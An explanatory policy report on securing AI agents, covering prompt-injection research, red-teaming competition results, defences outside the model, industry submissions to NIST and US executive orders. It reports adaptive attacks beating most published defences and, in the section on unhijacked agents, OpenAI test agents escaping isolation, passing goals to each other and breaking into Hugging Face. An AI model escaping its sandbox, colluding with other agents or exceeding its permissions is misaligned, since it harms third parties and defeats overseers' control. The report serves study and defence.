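*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in published defences. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, some against injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants, the success rate rose above 90% against most of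 the defences. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions to emphasise them had let through as little as 1% of standard attacks, but adapted attacks beat both more than 95% of the time.

In their comments on NIST's request about agents, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited success rates above 90% for adaptive attacks (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*).

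The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much a criminal would have to spend to break it, so they gave the attackers generous computing budgets and tested each defence on its own. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten hostile letters will get through at the benefits office. It is safer to conclude that a vendor's claim that attacks almost never succeed means little unless somebody has tried hard to break that particular product.

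Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition that gives a better idea of how often a single attempt works. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

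CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model tested. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models, which suggests a shared weakness in how models follow instructions.

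These rates could be too high for a real office, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. The rates could also be too low, because the 272,000 attempts include abandoned drafts, and a criminal who found a wording that worked would reuse it. Some of the companies whose models were tested also sponsored the contest and helped design the scenarios, though the organisers hid the models' names from participants. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

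### What happens when attackers can keep trying

Even a low success rate adds up when attempts are cheap. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the filter stops one attempt is 0.99, so the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

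1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 letters has a 63% chance of success. A filter that stops 99.9% cuts this to about 10%, but sending 1,000 letters raises it back to 63%. If the competition's rates worked in the same way, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for a 50% chance of success against the most resistant model and about eight against the least resistant.

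Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who can see his failures will learn from them and improve his odds, but he gains nothing by repeating an attack that can't work. CAISI's staff tested attacks on five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. The rate was lower probably because some tasks were much harder to bring about than others. The 63% figure is therefore more useful as a warning about repeated attempts than as a forecast.

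Filters also affect honest claimants. Suppose 10,000 letters arrive in a month, ten of them hostile, and a filter catches 99% of the hostile letters but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 110 letters, about 100 of them honest. If the office discards the flagged letters, those 100 people get no answer. If clerks read them, they will spend most of that time on false alarms and may stop looking carefully. Li and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for agents, because agents take in a lot of harmless material and even short checks add up over many steps.

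### Evidence from products in use

Most of the numbers come from test environments, but the attack also works on commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of demonstrations in 2024 and 2025, several by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. These were carried out by researchers and were not crimes with known victims. Li and colleagues call indirect injection "increasingly common" but don't give a count.

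Agent products also have ordinary software flaws. One in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click, and it did not involve the language model. An agency that focused only on prompt injection would miss flaws like this one.

The shortage of public cases of prompt injection is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack can leave logs that look like normal work. It also means nobody has a good estimate of how often criminals use the technique.

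### Defences outside the model

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, so designers also try to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike told NIST that agents need at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

This layer is ordinary code that checks each action the model requests against fixed rules. For example, it could refuse to open any record except the one for the current case, or limit how many letters the assistant can post in an hour. The attacker's wording has no effect on the rules, because the code doesn't interpret the letter. In the example above, the one-record rule would have blocked the search. But a rule stops only the actions that someone foresaw. The competition's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work,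 such as marking an email as read, which few offices would ban. Strict rules also interfere with legitimate work. For example, if a widow writes about her late husband's pension, the assistant may need both of their records.

A design called CaMeL uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted material but can't change the plan. Ordinary code tracks which values came from the untrusted material and prevents them from influencing privileged actions. This works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. It is harder to apply when the next step depends on the untrusted material itself, as it often does when an agent handles letters to a benefits office.

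Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs, limits the damage from a successful attack. If the agent can open only one record at a time, an injection leaks one record rather than the whole database. According to MeriTalk, CISA and the NSA have issued guidance on agents with more access than their tasks require. But it is hard to work out what each task needs when the agent chooses its steps as it goes, and very detailed permissions are hard to write and maintain. Li and colleagues suggest starting with roles, as organisations already do for their staff, and adding a limit on the total risk that an agent may take.

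Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so that any malicious code it runs can't reach the office's other systems. It doesn't prevent misuse of the tools the agent is allowed to use, so a sandboxed assistant with a posting tool can still post the wrong letter. Cognition AI, which sells a coding agent, told NIST that it prefers virtual machines to containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the core of the host computer's operating system. Virtual machines isolate the agent more strongly but generally use more computing power.

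Giving an AI agent its own identity helps an office trace what the agent did. If the agent works through a clerk's account, the logs don't show which of them did what. With a separate account, the office can also cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that its questions about agent security could not be answered without considering identity. CrowdStrike's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends linking each agent to the person who created it. Two industry coalitions want records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did, according to Andy Kotz. These measures don't prevent injection, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity. Separate identities also give the office more accounts to manage.

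Monitoring can catch unusual behaviour, such as an assistant that normally opens one record per letter suddenly opening 50. Elastic, a software company, proposed a system that learns an agent's normal pattern, isolates the agent if it departs from that pattern, and reverses its actions before the damage spreads. Only some mistakes can be reversed. The office can restore an old address, but it can't take back a letter the attacker has already read. The methods are also immature. Several groups told NIST that standards for logging agents' actions are underdeveloped, and CAISI asked in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) how far such reversals have been put into practice.

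Human approval can stop harmful actions that no rule anticipates. Li and colleagues regard it, along with lists of permitted tools, as the most mature kind of defence. But it takes staff time, and a clerk who gets 50 requests a day, nearly all of them fine, will probably start approving them without reading. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when the estimated risk of an action passes a threshold, though an attacker may then choose actions that look low-risk. The clerk also needs to see the actual letter and address, because an injection can affect the agent's summary of them.

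The benefits office could probably protect itself fairly well with a one-record rule and a clerk's approval for any letter going to a recently changed address, but it would lose some of the time the agent was meant to save.

### Agents that nobody has hijacked

An agent can also do harm when nobody has planted any instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got round the isolation, left each other messages on a shared software server and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. The research organisation METR counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 exchanging messages, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported.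 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, described unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. Nobody had told the agents to attack. OpenAI found that they had taken on goals from each other's messages, much as a hijacked agent takes them from an attacker's letter. Some of the usual defences were in place, but the isolation had a gap because the agents needed the shared server to install software. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company saw the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, as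 much as of security.

NIST counts harm caused by an authorised agent among the security risks of agents, but federal law has no separate category for it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or one that breaks, or is about to break, the law or security policies. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that this act and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling incidents, don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

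Suppose the benefits office's assistant has permission to change addresses and, without any attacker, changes 400 of them wrongly. Payments go astray, and the office can no longer trust its records. The data have lost their integrity, which is one of the three goals of security. But it is hard to argue that the assistant acted without authority, because the office had given it permission to change addresses.

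The second part of the definition might still cover the case if the office had a security policy against changing an address without proof, because the assistant would have broken it. But there may have been no such policy, and a rule about proof of address may not count as a security policy. The same two-part definition appears in *3004.470-2 Definitions*, part of the Department of Homeland Security's purchasing rules, so the question could also arise for the department's contractors.

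The Hugging Face breach is easier to classify than the case of the 400 addresses. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so if those had been federal systems, the break-in would have met the definition of a security incident whatever the agents' purpose. The dispute matters most for agents that stay within their permissions. An agency could reasonably decide that these agents' mistakes are not security incidents, and its security staff might then never investigate them.

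## Why do firms ask governments to make the security of AI a priority?

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST about the gap in the legal definition of an incident because NIST had asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents. Firms often answer such requests, and their letters are public. NIST's request is one of the three that matter most for AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, made the other two, asking about national AI priorities in 2023 and about a planned AI Action Plan in early 2025. The firms gave reasons why the government should care about AI security, and many also had something to sell.

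### What the firms asked for

CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting break-ins, wrote to the government in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so its letters are a good record of how the requests changed. CrowdStrike's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was almost entirely about using AI to defend other systems. The company suggested that state and local governments consider buying security products that use AI, and that federal grants cover the outside contractors who run such products for them. It also described Charlotte, its AI assistant for security analysts. The only weakness in AI models it named was hallucination (made-up answers), which it said Charlotte's data dealt with.

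By March 2025, other firms were writing about protecting AI itself. Protect AI, a three-year-old maker of AI security tools, asked OSTP to make scanning model files a routine part of software checks. It also wanted continuous red teaming, monitoring of AI systems while they run, cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering with a model, and logs that nobody can alter. For the military, it wanted software that automatically blocks any model that fails a security assessment.

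HackerOne, a company that works with ethical hackers to find flaws, asked for incentives to red-team high-risk AI systems before release and periodically afterwards, a standard way to report flaws, and legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith (Cohen, *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*). The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, was more concerned with misuse. Its *FMF Response* (2025) asked for public research into measuring what advanced models can do, and for voluntary testing by government experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

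CrowdStrike changed its emphasis later that year. When OSTP asked which regulations were holding AI back, CrowdStrike's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replied in October that any new rules should encourage "the security of AI itself". In December, its *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a response to the Commerce Department's request for comments on a programme to export American AI, listed prompt injection, data theft and supply-chain attacks as reasons to make the security of AI systems fundamental to the programme. By March 2026, CrowdStrike was calling the layers of software and hardware beneath AI "the attack surface of the future".

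The agencies' questions explain some of this change. In 2023, OSTP asked how AI could find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so a letter about using AI for defence was a fair answer. In 2026, CAISI asked specifically about attacks on agents, and said it did not want general comments on generative AI or on criminals' use of agents. But nobody had asked CrowdStrike about protecting AI in October 2025. By then, both agents and products for securing them had spread, and the letters alone can't show which mattered more to the company.

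CrowdStrike ended its 2023 and December 2025 letters with almost the same sentence, asking for regularly revised principles rather than prescriptive requirements. It wants the government to treat AI security as important without telling firms how to achieve it.

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 substantive comments in the 2026 round, from AI developers, banks, defence contractors, telephone companies, universities and trade associations. The requests were more technical than before. Firms wanted versions of existing NIST guidance written for agents, fixed checks outside the model, separate identities for agents and common tests. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI flaws like the existing one for ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum now asked for research on prompt injection, including adversarial tests in highly realistic settings, and for guidance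 on how much access agents should have to tools.

### Do buyers hold back because they don't trust AI?

The most common economic reason firms give is that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so better security would help the whole industry grow. The government accepts this argument too. CAISI's request said that security risks, if left alone, could "undermine consumer confidence, and curb adoption".

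TechNet (2026), a lobby group of technology executives, said that organisations need to know who deployed an AI agent, what it may do, whom it acts for and who answers for its mistakes. According to TechNet, they often can't find this out reliably, especially when an agent works across several companies' systems, and this makes regulated industries and government offices hesitate to use agents. A benefits office would indeed be reckless to let a vendor's agent change claimants' addresses without knowing these things.

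The evidence that distrust is slowing adoption in general is weak. Palo Alto Networks' *A Policy Roadmap for Secure AI by Design* (2025) argues instead that organisations have adopted AI so quickly that security has fallen behind. The company, which sells security products, cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of the large American companies in the S&P 500 reported AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. This doesn't show that distrust is slowing adoption, because a company can warn its investors about AI while buying more of it.

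In a letter, CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, called the lack of standard tests a significant barrier to the use of agents. Further on, it said that the main obstacle was old computer systems that agents can't connect to safely. Better security for agents would do little to fix those systems.

CAISI asked how far security problems were discouraging the use of agents, but did not include the question in its shortlist for people with time to answer only a few. Wallsten and Oh Lam's index lists only nine filings that address it by number, though others responded to the broader question it was part of. The argument that security problems discourage use is probably right about agents in banks, hospitals and government offices, but less so about chatbots, which people have adopted without much hesitation.

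Even if buyers care about security, competition won't lead sellers to provide it without government involvement unless buyers can tell a secure product from an insecure one. Suppose two vendors offer the benefits office similar assistants, and one charges $200,000 a year more because it spends that much on finding and fixing weaknesses. If the office can't tell that the more expensive assistant is more secure, it will buy the cheaper one, and the careful vendor will have to cut its security spending or lose customers.

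Vendors can't easily help buyers compare products by publishing their own results, since an agent that resists 89% of standard attacks may resist only 19% of attacks written for it. A private laboratory could test the products, but it has a reason to be lenient if the vendor chooses and pays it. This is a good argument for the open testing tools that CCIA and TechNet requested, and for public research on measurement. It is a weaker argument for the firms' other requests, because buyers who could compare products could decide how much security to pay for.

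### The government's own systems

The government is itself a large user of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI by Design* (2026) cites a federal inventory in which 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up 70% from 2024. The total doesn't show how many of these systems handle sensitive records or read text from strangers, and some of the increase may come from more thorough reporting. If one in 20 resembled the benefits assistant, there would be about 180 such systems.

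The best reason for making AI security a federal priority is that agencies already have a legal duty to protect their systems, and AI is now part of those systems. This argument doesn't require anyone to show that the market for AI has failed. Agencies also face less public pressure than companies do, because a person claiming benefits can't switch to another benefits office after a data leak the way a bank customer can switch banks. Orders from above therefore have to supply some of the pressure that companies get from competition.

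Protect AI applied the argument to the armed forces, warning that an attacker who manipulated a military model could make it misidentify targets or produce false intelligence. The company cited some general articles and research on fooling the vision systems of drones, so its warning is better read as a plausible scenario than as a report of attacks.

The argument covers what agencies run and buy, and gives the government little reason to interfere with a shop's chatbot. Government purchasing could have wider effects, though. CCIA suggested using the government's buying power to promote products that are secure by design, and buying from many vendors with good security records so that one failure does less damage. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Innovation Nation* (2025), the transcript of a hearing at Stanford University, shows that Mark Green, then the committee's chairman,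 also wanted more demand for such products. A vendor that makes its assistant more secure for federal offices may sell the same version to everyone, or it may keep a separate government version at a higher price, in which case other customers gain nothing.

### Sharing information about attacks

Information about attacks is easy to copy and useful to everyone. If one developer discovers a wording that hijacks AI agents, it could warn the others by email. But the warning would help its competitors, might embarrass it and could reach attackers. The developer gets nothing in return unless the others share too, so each firm is tempted to use the others' warnings without sharing its own. Many firms therefore want the government to organise the sharing.

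Large AI developers have already organised some sharing of security information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that the group had also allocated more than $10 million in funding. No single firm would supply the information alone, but six competitors were able to agree to share it without being ordered to.

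The Forum has only six members, so each can notice if another never contributes. Such an arrangement would be much harder to run among thousands of companies that build agents on other firms' models, and those companies don't benefit from the members' warnings unless somebody passes them on. The Forum says it wants to support cooperation with the wider industry over time. A government centre could include small vendors and agencies sooner, though large developers might tell it less than they tell each other.

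The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, partly blamed antitrust law for firms' silence, because competitors who cooperate risk breaking it. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on which kinds of cooperation were allowed, and in February 2026 they began work on a replacement. The Institute wanted a safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety and security, meaning a rule that protects firms from prosecution if they stay within stated limits.

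The Forum's members signed their agreement less than four months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, so legal doubt didn't stop them. But they are among the richest companies in the world and can pay for good legal advice, while a small firm might not take the risk.

The agencies also left in place a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It describes this information mainly as things like the fingerprints of malicious files and the addresses of malicious websites. The Institute proposed adding patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned data to the description. This would cost almost nothing, and it is hard to think of a good objection.

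Independent researchers who probe a company's AI system without permission may be breaking the law or the company's terms of use, even if they only want to report a flaw. HackerOne asked for legal protection for these researchers. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favours limited government, agreed that the law was unclear and asked NIST and CISA to define what researchers may do. Firms can invite testing of their own products, but they can't change the law on testing other companies' products. Legal protection would depend on a definition of good faith, which is hard to write because a thief who copies claimants' records could also say that he was testing the system.

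The Frontier Model Forum also pointed out in 2025 that some expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons exists only within government, so developers can't buy it. This is a convincing reason for governments to test advanced models, but such tests concern what a model could help a criminal do, and would not make the benefits assistant any harder to hijack.

### One set of standards instead of many

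TechNet told NIST that incompatible identity systems raise costs, make audits inconsistent and complicate the response to incidents. As a simplified example, suppose 20 companies make agents that need to log in to 50 online services, and each service checks an agent's identity in its own way. The companies might have to build up to 20 × 50 = 1,000 connections. If everyone used one method, each company and each service would have to adopt it only once, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70 adoptions.

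Industries often agree on standards without the government, and the AI industry has started to do so. TechNet and CCIA both recommended principles written by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and both referred to Agent2Agent, a shared method for agents to communicate. But TechNet worried that one company might end up owning the standard. It warned of "pay to play" schemes, in which developers would have to buy certificates or licences before other systems would accept their agents. NIST doesn't sell agents or login services, so it is a natural body to bring the companies together.

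Firms also complain about conflicting laws, which no industry group can fix. In October 2025, CrowdStrike told OSTP that federal agencies, states and industry regulators impose overlapping and sometimes contradictory requirements. R Street counted about 20 state privacy laws and wanted one federal law to replace them. A single law would save firms money, but it may not improve security, especially if it is weaker than the state laws it replaces.

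CrowdStrike gave an example of a rule it thought no longer fitted. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of models that make financial decisions. According to CrowdStrike, some banks now apply it to every product that uses AI, including security software, and ask suppliers to describe all their algorithms. CrowdStrike called this a burden on both banks and suppliers.

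The security of AI may well be a priority. But a security product that relies on a trained model is also an AI application, and attackers try to get past it. Researchers have found a universal way to bypass one malware detector. A bank that depends on such a product has a reason to ask how it works, and CrowdStrike is one of the companies that would have to answer. CrowdStrike wants the government to encourage the security of AI, but it could have said more about what a bank should be able to find out.

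R Street argued that an AI system managing an electricity substation and one reading medical records face different dangers. It asked CISA to write separate voluntary security frameworks with the agencies that oversee each industry, instead of a single standard. The two positions are compatible if a common base has additions for particular uses, which is roughly how NIST's overlays work.

### Are attackers targeting AI?

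Many firms say that criminals and hostile states are already attacking AI systems. Protect AI gave OSTP several examples, but they are less alarming than they first appear. It cited a North Korean group that put malicious Python packages on the public index PyPI in 2024, but acknowledged that the group had not specifically targeted AI models. Security researchers found two of its other examples, exposed Hugging Face tokens and a set of flaws in a Microsoft service for building health chatbots. Torchtriton, the malicious package that got into PyTorch, did reach AI developers, though its creator denied any bad intent. As evidence of the danger to financial trading systems, Protect AI cited what it called a RAND study, which RAND had published as a commentary.

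CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that the number of "AI-enabled" attackers had risen 89% in a year, that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they entered, and that break-ins aimed at cloud services had risen 37%. It concluded that models, training data and agents need strong protection. None of these figures measures attacks on AI applications, and the 89% figure belongs to the Thwart side because it is about attackers who use AI. The cloud figure is still relevant, since many AI applications run on cloud services and would be exposed to the same break-ins.

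R Street warned against "exaggerated fears" and wanted policy to concentrate on threats backed by evidence, such as attacks on models and data breaches. Its most concrete example was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. R1 was easy to jailbreak and its users' chat histories leaked, which was a failure to secure an AI application. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was also real, but agents from an OpenAI test carried it out.

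There is little public evidence that hostile states or criminals often attack AI applications through their models. That may change quickly as agents get access to more money and records, and successful prompt injections are hard to spot in logs. Governments would probably act too late if they waited for a long list of victims, but firms overstate the evidence when they present the threat as already well documented.

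HackerOne's summary and Green's opening statement both cited an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost about $4.9 million in 2024. Green used it to argue that attackers have the advantage, because a criminal with a laptop can cause millions of dollars of damage. The figure covers data breaches of all kinds, and it is a poor argument for government action even if attacks are common, because a company that expects to lose $4.9 million has a good reason to buy protection without being told to.

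The better argument concerns losses that fall on other people. Suppose a company that hosts AI assistants has a 10% chance each year of a serious breach, which would cost the company $5 million and its customers and their clients $45 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would halve the chance, from 10% to 5%. The company's expected saving is:

0.05 × $5 million = $250,000

For everyone together it is:

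0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

Society would gain more from the safeguard than it costs, but the company has good reason not to buy it. The numbers are invented, and good contracts could make the company pay for more of the damage, but claimants whose records leak usually have no contract with the company. The argument applies to ordinary software too, because it doesn't depend on attackers having any special interest in AI. It supports making someone responsible for the losses, which is more than most of the firms requested.

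### What the firms sell

Firms often asked the government to promote the things they make. The table gives some examples. The entries for Okta, GoDaddy and Elastic come from Wallsten and Oh Lam's survey of the 2026 comments.

| Filer | What it wanted | Its business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Model scanning, red teaming, monitoring of running systems | Tools for all three |
| HackerOne | Incentives for red teaming, protection for researchers | Work with ethical hackers |
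| Okta | Separate digital identities for agents | Login and identity software |
| GoDaddy | A naming service for agents, based on web domains | Web domains |
| Elastic | Automatic detection and isolation of suspicious agents | Search and security software |
| Frontier Model Forum | Public research on testing and prompt injection | Represents six AI developers |

Protect AI is the clearest case. The main recommendations in its letter were supply-chain security, red teaming and the monitoring of running systems. The company, which had raised $107 million from investors, ended the letter with a note about itself that listed the same three as its products.

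Four months later, on 22 July, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI. Jamison (2025) reported that Protect AI's technology would go into Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' platform for securing AI, which would offer model scanning, red teaming, protection of running systems and checks for unsafe settings ("posture management"). When it first announced the deal, Palo Alto Networks said that the platform would meet companies' "requirements for model scanning". A government that made scanning routine would create more such requirements.

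Palo Alto Networks published its policy roadmap that November. Its four parts cover what needs protecting (applications, agents, models, data and infrastructure), the threats, the relevant standards and the technology that organisations should use. The 2026 summary lists eight kinds of technology, starting with scanning, posture management, red teaming and protection of running systems. It also lists an "agent security gateway", a checkpoint that agents' traffic passes through. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Portkey, which makes such a gateway, and is adding it to Prisma AIRS.

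The first two parts of the roadmap describe the subject reasonably well and agree with much of the independent research. The fourth is close to a product catalogue. The roadmap also argues that older security products were not designed for threats to AI and that organisations can no longer simply adapt them. This is true of prompt injection, but less true of malicious packages, stolen passwords and excessive access, where ordinary tools and good habits still help a lot. An agency that took the advice literally could buy several new products before limiting which records its AI assistant can open.

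In a 2026 letter to NIST, CrowdStrike recommended "AI Detection and Response", which it described as an emerging category of security software, and warned that organisations without such a tool might not know which AI agents they had. In separate comments on identity, it said organisations need "a modern control plane" for agents, meaning a central system for managing them, and cited its own article on how it secures agents.

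Firms that sell AI security products may still be right to recommend them. They know about AI security because they work on it, and a company that believes in scanning models will naturally both sell scanners and recommend them. But a vendor's recommendation of its own kind of product is weak evidence that the product is worth the money. A firm's statement is more persuasive when it is awkward for the firm. The Frontier Model Forum's members sell the models that power many agents, yet the Forum called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". That is better evidence than the same statement from a company that sells filters, although the developers also benefit if public money pays for research on the problem.

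### Where firms and think tanks agree

In 2026, firms with very different interests agreed that NIST should extend its existing guidance to agents rather than create a new system. Wallsten and Oh Lam found this to be the most common position. Its supporters included Amazon, Microsoft, the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi, the telephone industry association USTelecom and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre. CrowdStrike also agreed, and in its letter on exports it had already recommended SP 800-53 as a general baseline.

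Companies that already follow NIST's guidance have an obvious reason to prefer extending it, because a new system would mean new paperwork and perhaps a new regulator. But the research centre also prefers this, and it has no products to certify. Extending the guidance is also practical, because agencies already know SP 800-53 and an AI assistant needs passwords, logs and updates like any other software. Many filers thought that NIST's guidelines on digital identity were the right foundation for agents but incomplete.

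Those who agree that the guidance should be extended disagree about how much force it should have. Wallsten and Oh Lam list nine trade associations and similar groups, including TechNet, CCIA and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that wanted it to be voluntary and flexible. CCIA wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it expects, let firms decide how to reach them, and check whether existing laws already cover a problem before writing new ones. Several of these groups stressed how much money was at stake, and the Consumer Technology Association mentioned $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. That may be a reason to avoid clumsy rules, but it doesn't show whether voluntary guidance would be enough to keep agents secure.

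Think tanks also disagreed about what the government should do beyond guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute favoured "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try new products under a regulator's supervision. These are legal arrangements, unlike the sandboxes that isolate agents. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a standard framework for deciding who gets access to AI with advanced hacking abilities, and a system for overseeing agents as they run and reporting incidents. The access framework is meant more to stop attackers from using AI than to protect AI itself.

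R Street agreed with the firms that American leadership in AI depends on security. It opposed licensing and certification for open-source models and wanted developers of low-risk models to have broader protection from lawsuits. For personal data, however, it wanted Congress to include security requirements in a federal privacy law, because existing federal and state rules leave gaps and some organisations that hold sensitive data probably protect it badly. R Street generally trusts markets, so this proposal is a notable admission that the market has not been enough. The law would also bind private companies, which most of the trade associations were trying to avoid.

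## How did federal cybersecurity policy come to cover AI?

The federal government was setting security conditions for its software suppliers two years before firms began writing to it about AI. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which let them into the systems of several agencies that used it. In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, which Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* describes as a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents. According to a NIST progress report, the order was meant to fix a software supply chain that often lacked transparency and adequate controls against tampering.

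Under the order, NIST wrote guidance on developing software securely, now called the Secure Software Development Framework. OMB had to make agencies use only software whose makers attested, or formally declared, that they followed such practices. An AI application is software, so in principle its maker would have to attest too. But an attestation covers how a company develops its software, so a vendor could follow every practice and still sell the benefits office an assistant that obeys instructions in a claimant's letter.

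### Biden's order on AI

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it concerned matters other than security, such as jobs, civil rights and privacy, but it also gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the software framework, covering generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that could seriously help people to make weapons or hack, or that could evade human control.

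NIST also had to write guidelines for red teaming. Regulators had to assess every year how the use of AI might expose critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to attack or failure. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks on AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had to try using AI to find flaws in government software, which is part of the Defend job.

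The order's toughest demand on companies relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of dual-use models had to report how they protected the training process, what they did to keep the weights safe and how the models performed in red teaming. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters, able in theory to perform 10^20 operations a second, had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in:

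10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real training takes longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

The reporting rule did not set a minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor safeguards could comply by describing them. It also covered very few firms. The benefits office's vendor would have had to report only if it had itself developed a model of that size, and the report would not have covered the office's manual or search tool.

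A slower process might have affected more companies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's framework for managing AI risks into security guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to make some or all of those guidelines mandatory. On that timetable, the 240 days ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

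### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order lists 14110 among those it revokes, and Trump confirmed this in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March. Secondary accounts disagree about which order revoked 14110, probably because he signed another order on AI three days later.

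The revocation removed the basis for the continuing duties, including the company reports, the yearly assessments and the move towards mandatory guidelines. It had less effect on one-off documents, because NIST's 270-day deadlines had passed in July 2024 and revoking an order doesn't withdraw the guidance issued under it. But Trump also told two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

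Trump's list of Biden orders to revoke left out Order 14028. It also left out Executive Order 14144, the White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which Biden had signed on 16 January, four days before leaving office. The omission of Order 14144 was probably deliberate, because the list included an order about former AmeriCorps volunteers that Biden signed the same day.

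### The AI clause that survived

Order 14144 was partly meant to make attestation more reliable, since some vendors had promised good practice and then left well-known flaws unfixed. Vendors would have had to send CISA their attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would have checked a sample, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results, naming the vendors. The director could also have referred attestations that failed the check to the attorney general.

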